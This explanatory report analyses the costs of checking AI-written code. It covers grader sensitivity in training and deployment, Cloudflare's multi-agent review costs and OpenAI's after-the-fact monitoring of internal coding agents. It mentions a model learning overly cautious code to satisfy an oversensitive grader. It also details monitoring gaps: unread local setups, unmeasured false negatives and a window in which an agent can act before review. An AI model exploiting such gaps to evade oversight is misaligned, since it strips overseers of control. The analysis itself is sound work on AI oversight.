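OpenAI uses separate verifiers for training and for people's pull requests. A simple example shows why. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a bug, and a person takes five minutes to check each flag. A sensitive verifier catches 95% of the bugs and wrongly flags 20% of the good changes. A less sensitive one catches 60% of the bugs and wrongly flags 2% of the good changes.

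| | Sensitive grader | Quieter grader |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught | 95 | 60 |
| False alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are right | 35% | 77% |
| Human time to check every flag | 22.9 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Human time per bug caught | 14 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

No one reads the flags in training, so the grader that raises fewer flags would save no human time there, and it would reward 40 buggy changes as if they were correct. Training graders can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended.

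The choice is less obvious in deployment. The sensitive grader takes 16.4 more hours to catch 35 more bugs, or 28 minutes per additional bug, and many bugs take far longer than that to deal with if they are missed. The case for the less sensitive grader depends mainly on whether developers would keep reading the sensitive grader's comments when two in three are wrong. Trębacz and colleagues doubt that they would.

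False alarms do some harm in training too, because they withhold reward from good code. If the model learns to satisfy an oversensitive grader, it may start to write overly cautious or stylised code that annoys users. This problem would appear in the finished product, not in the training records.

### What a review costs at Cloudflare

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (Cloudflare, 2026) gives the most complete public account of the time and money spent on review. Cloudflare's system uses up to seven specialised reviewers, for subjects such as security and performance, and a coordinator that removes duplicate findings and decides which are serious. It completed 131,246 reviews between March 10 and April 9, 2026.

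The median review cost $0.98 and took 3 minutes 39 seconds. At the 95th percentile, the figures were $2.93 and 7 minutes 29 seconds, and at the 99th, $4.45 and 10 minutes 21 seconds. Even the slow reviews were quick compared with the median wait for a first human review, which had often been hours.

Each review cost $1.19 on average. The system reviews a merge request (another name for a pull request) again when its author adds changes, so merge requests averaged 2.7 reviews and cost about $3.25 each. The total for the month was about $156,000.

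Cloudflare saves money by matching the review to the size and sensitivity of each change. Two agents review small changes, four review medium ones, and at least seven review large or security-related ones.

| Type of review | Reviews | Average cost | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 24,529 | $0.20 | 3% |
| Lite | 27,558 | $0.67 | 12% |
| Full | 78,611 | $1.68 | 85% |

A full review uses about three and a half times as many agents as a trivial one but costs more than eight times as much, partly because the changes are larger and the coordinator runs on a more expensive model. If every review cost as much as the average full review, the total cost would be about 41% higher. This figure overstates the savings from sorting, because a full review of a one-line change would cost less than the average full review.

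Cloudflare records a cost of zero for Kimi K2.5, one of the models, because it runs that model on its own service. The prices therefore leave out the 11.7 billion input tokens the model processed during the month. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million, those tokens would add about 4.5 cents to the cost of the average review. Cloudflare also reports a cache hit rate of 85.7%, but its token counts imply that only 71% of input came from the cache. The higher figure may leave out tokens written to the cache, which usually cost more than ordinary input.

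The models probably cost less than the time people spend on their findings. The system averaged 1.2 findings per review. If someone paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each finding, that time costs about $6 per review, five times the price of the models.

Engineers overrode the system on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. This is encouraging evidence that it rarely gets in the way, but Cloudflare designed the system to lean towards approval, so most merge requests would not need an override anyway. The share of blocked merge requests that engineers overrode would be a better measure of false alarms. Cloudflare reports the number of findings but not how many were correct, so we can calculate the cost per finding (about $0.98) but not the cost per bug caught.

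Some delay came from engineers cancelling jobs that they assumed had frozen, because the models could think for a long time without producing output. Telling them every 30 seconds that the model was still thinking almost eliminated the problem, though it didn't make the review any faster.

### Monitoring after the agent has acted

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents after they act. In March 2026, it reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model, monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

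Monitoring of this kind adds no delay to the agent's work, and it can use less computation than checking each action. Suppose a session has 100 actions and each adds 500 tokens to the transcript. A check before every action that reads everything so far processes

$$500\,(1+2+\dots+100)=2{,}525{,}000$$

tokens, while a monitor that reads the finished transcript once processes 50,000. If cached text costs a tenth of the ordinary price, the factor of 50 falls to about six. The real difference may be smaller still, because auto mode sends its classifier only part of the transcript. OpenAI also runs several monitors over each session, including older models, and each one adds to the bill.

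The monitor can't prevent the first harmful action, though, and an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in half an hour. By then a person can still undo edits under version control but can't undo the leak of a password.

The 99.9% is the share of traffic the monitor reads, not the share of bad behaviour it catches. OpenAI found that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as other cases. But employees notice only some problems, so this does not establish a false negative rate. The 0.1% of traffic the monitor does not read comes mostly from unusual or local setups, which may carry more or less risk than the rest.

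Human review time depends on how many sessions the monitor marks as serious. If it flagged one session in 1,000 and each flagged session took ten minutes to review, a million sessions would require about 167 hours of work. The 30-minute target adds a staffing cost beyond those hours, because someone has to be available whenever the agents are running, even if the monitor flags nothing.
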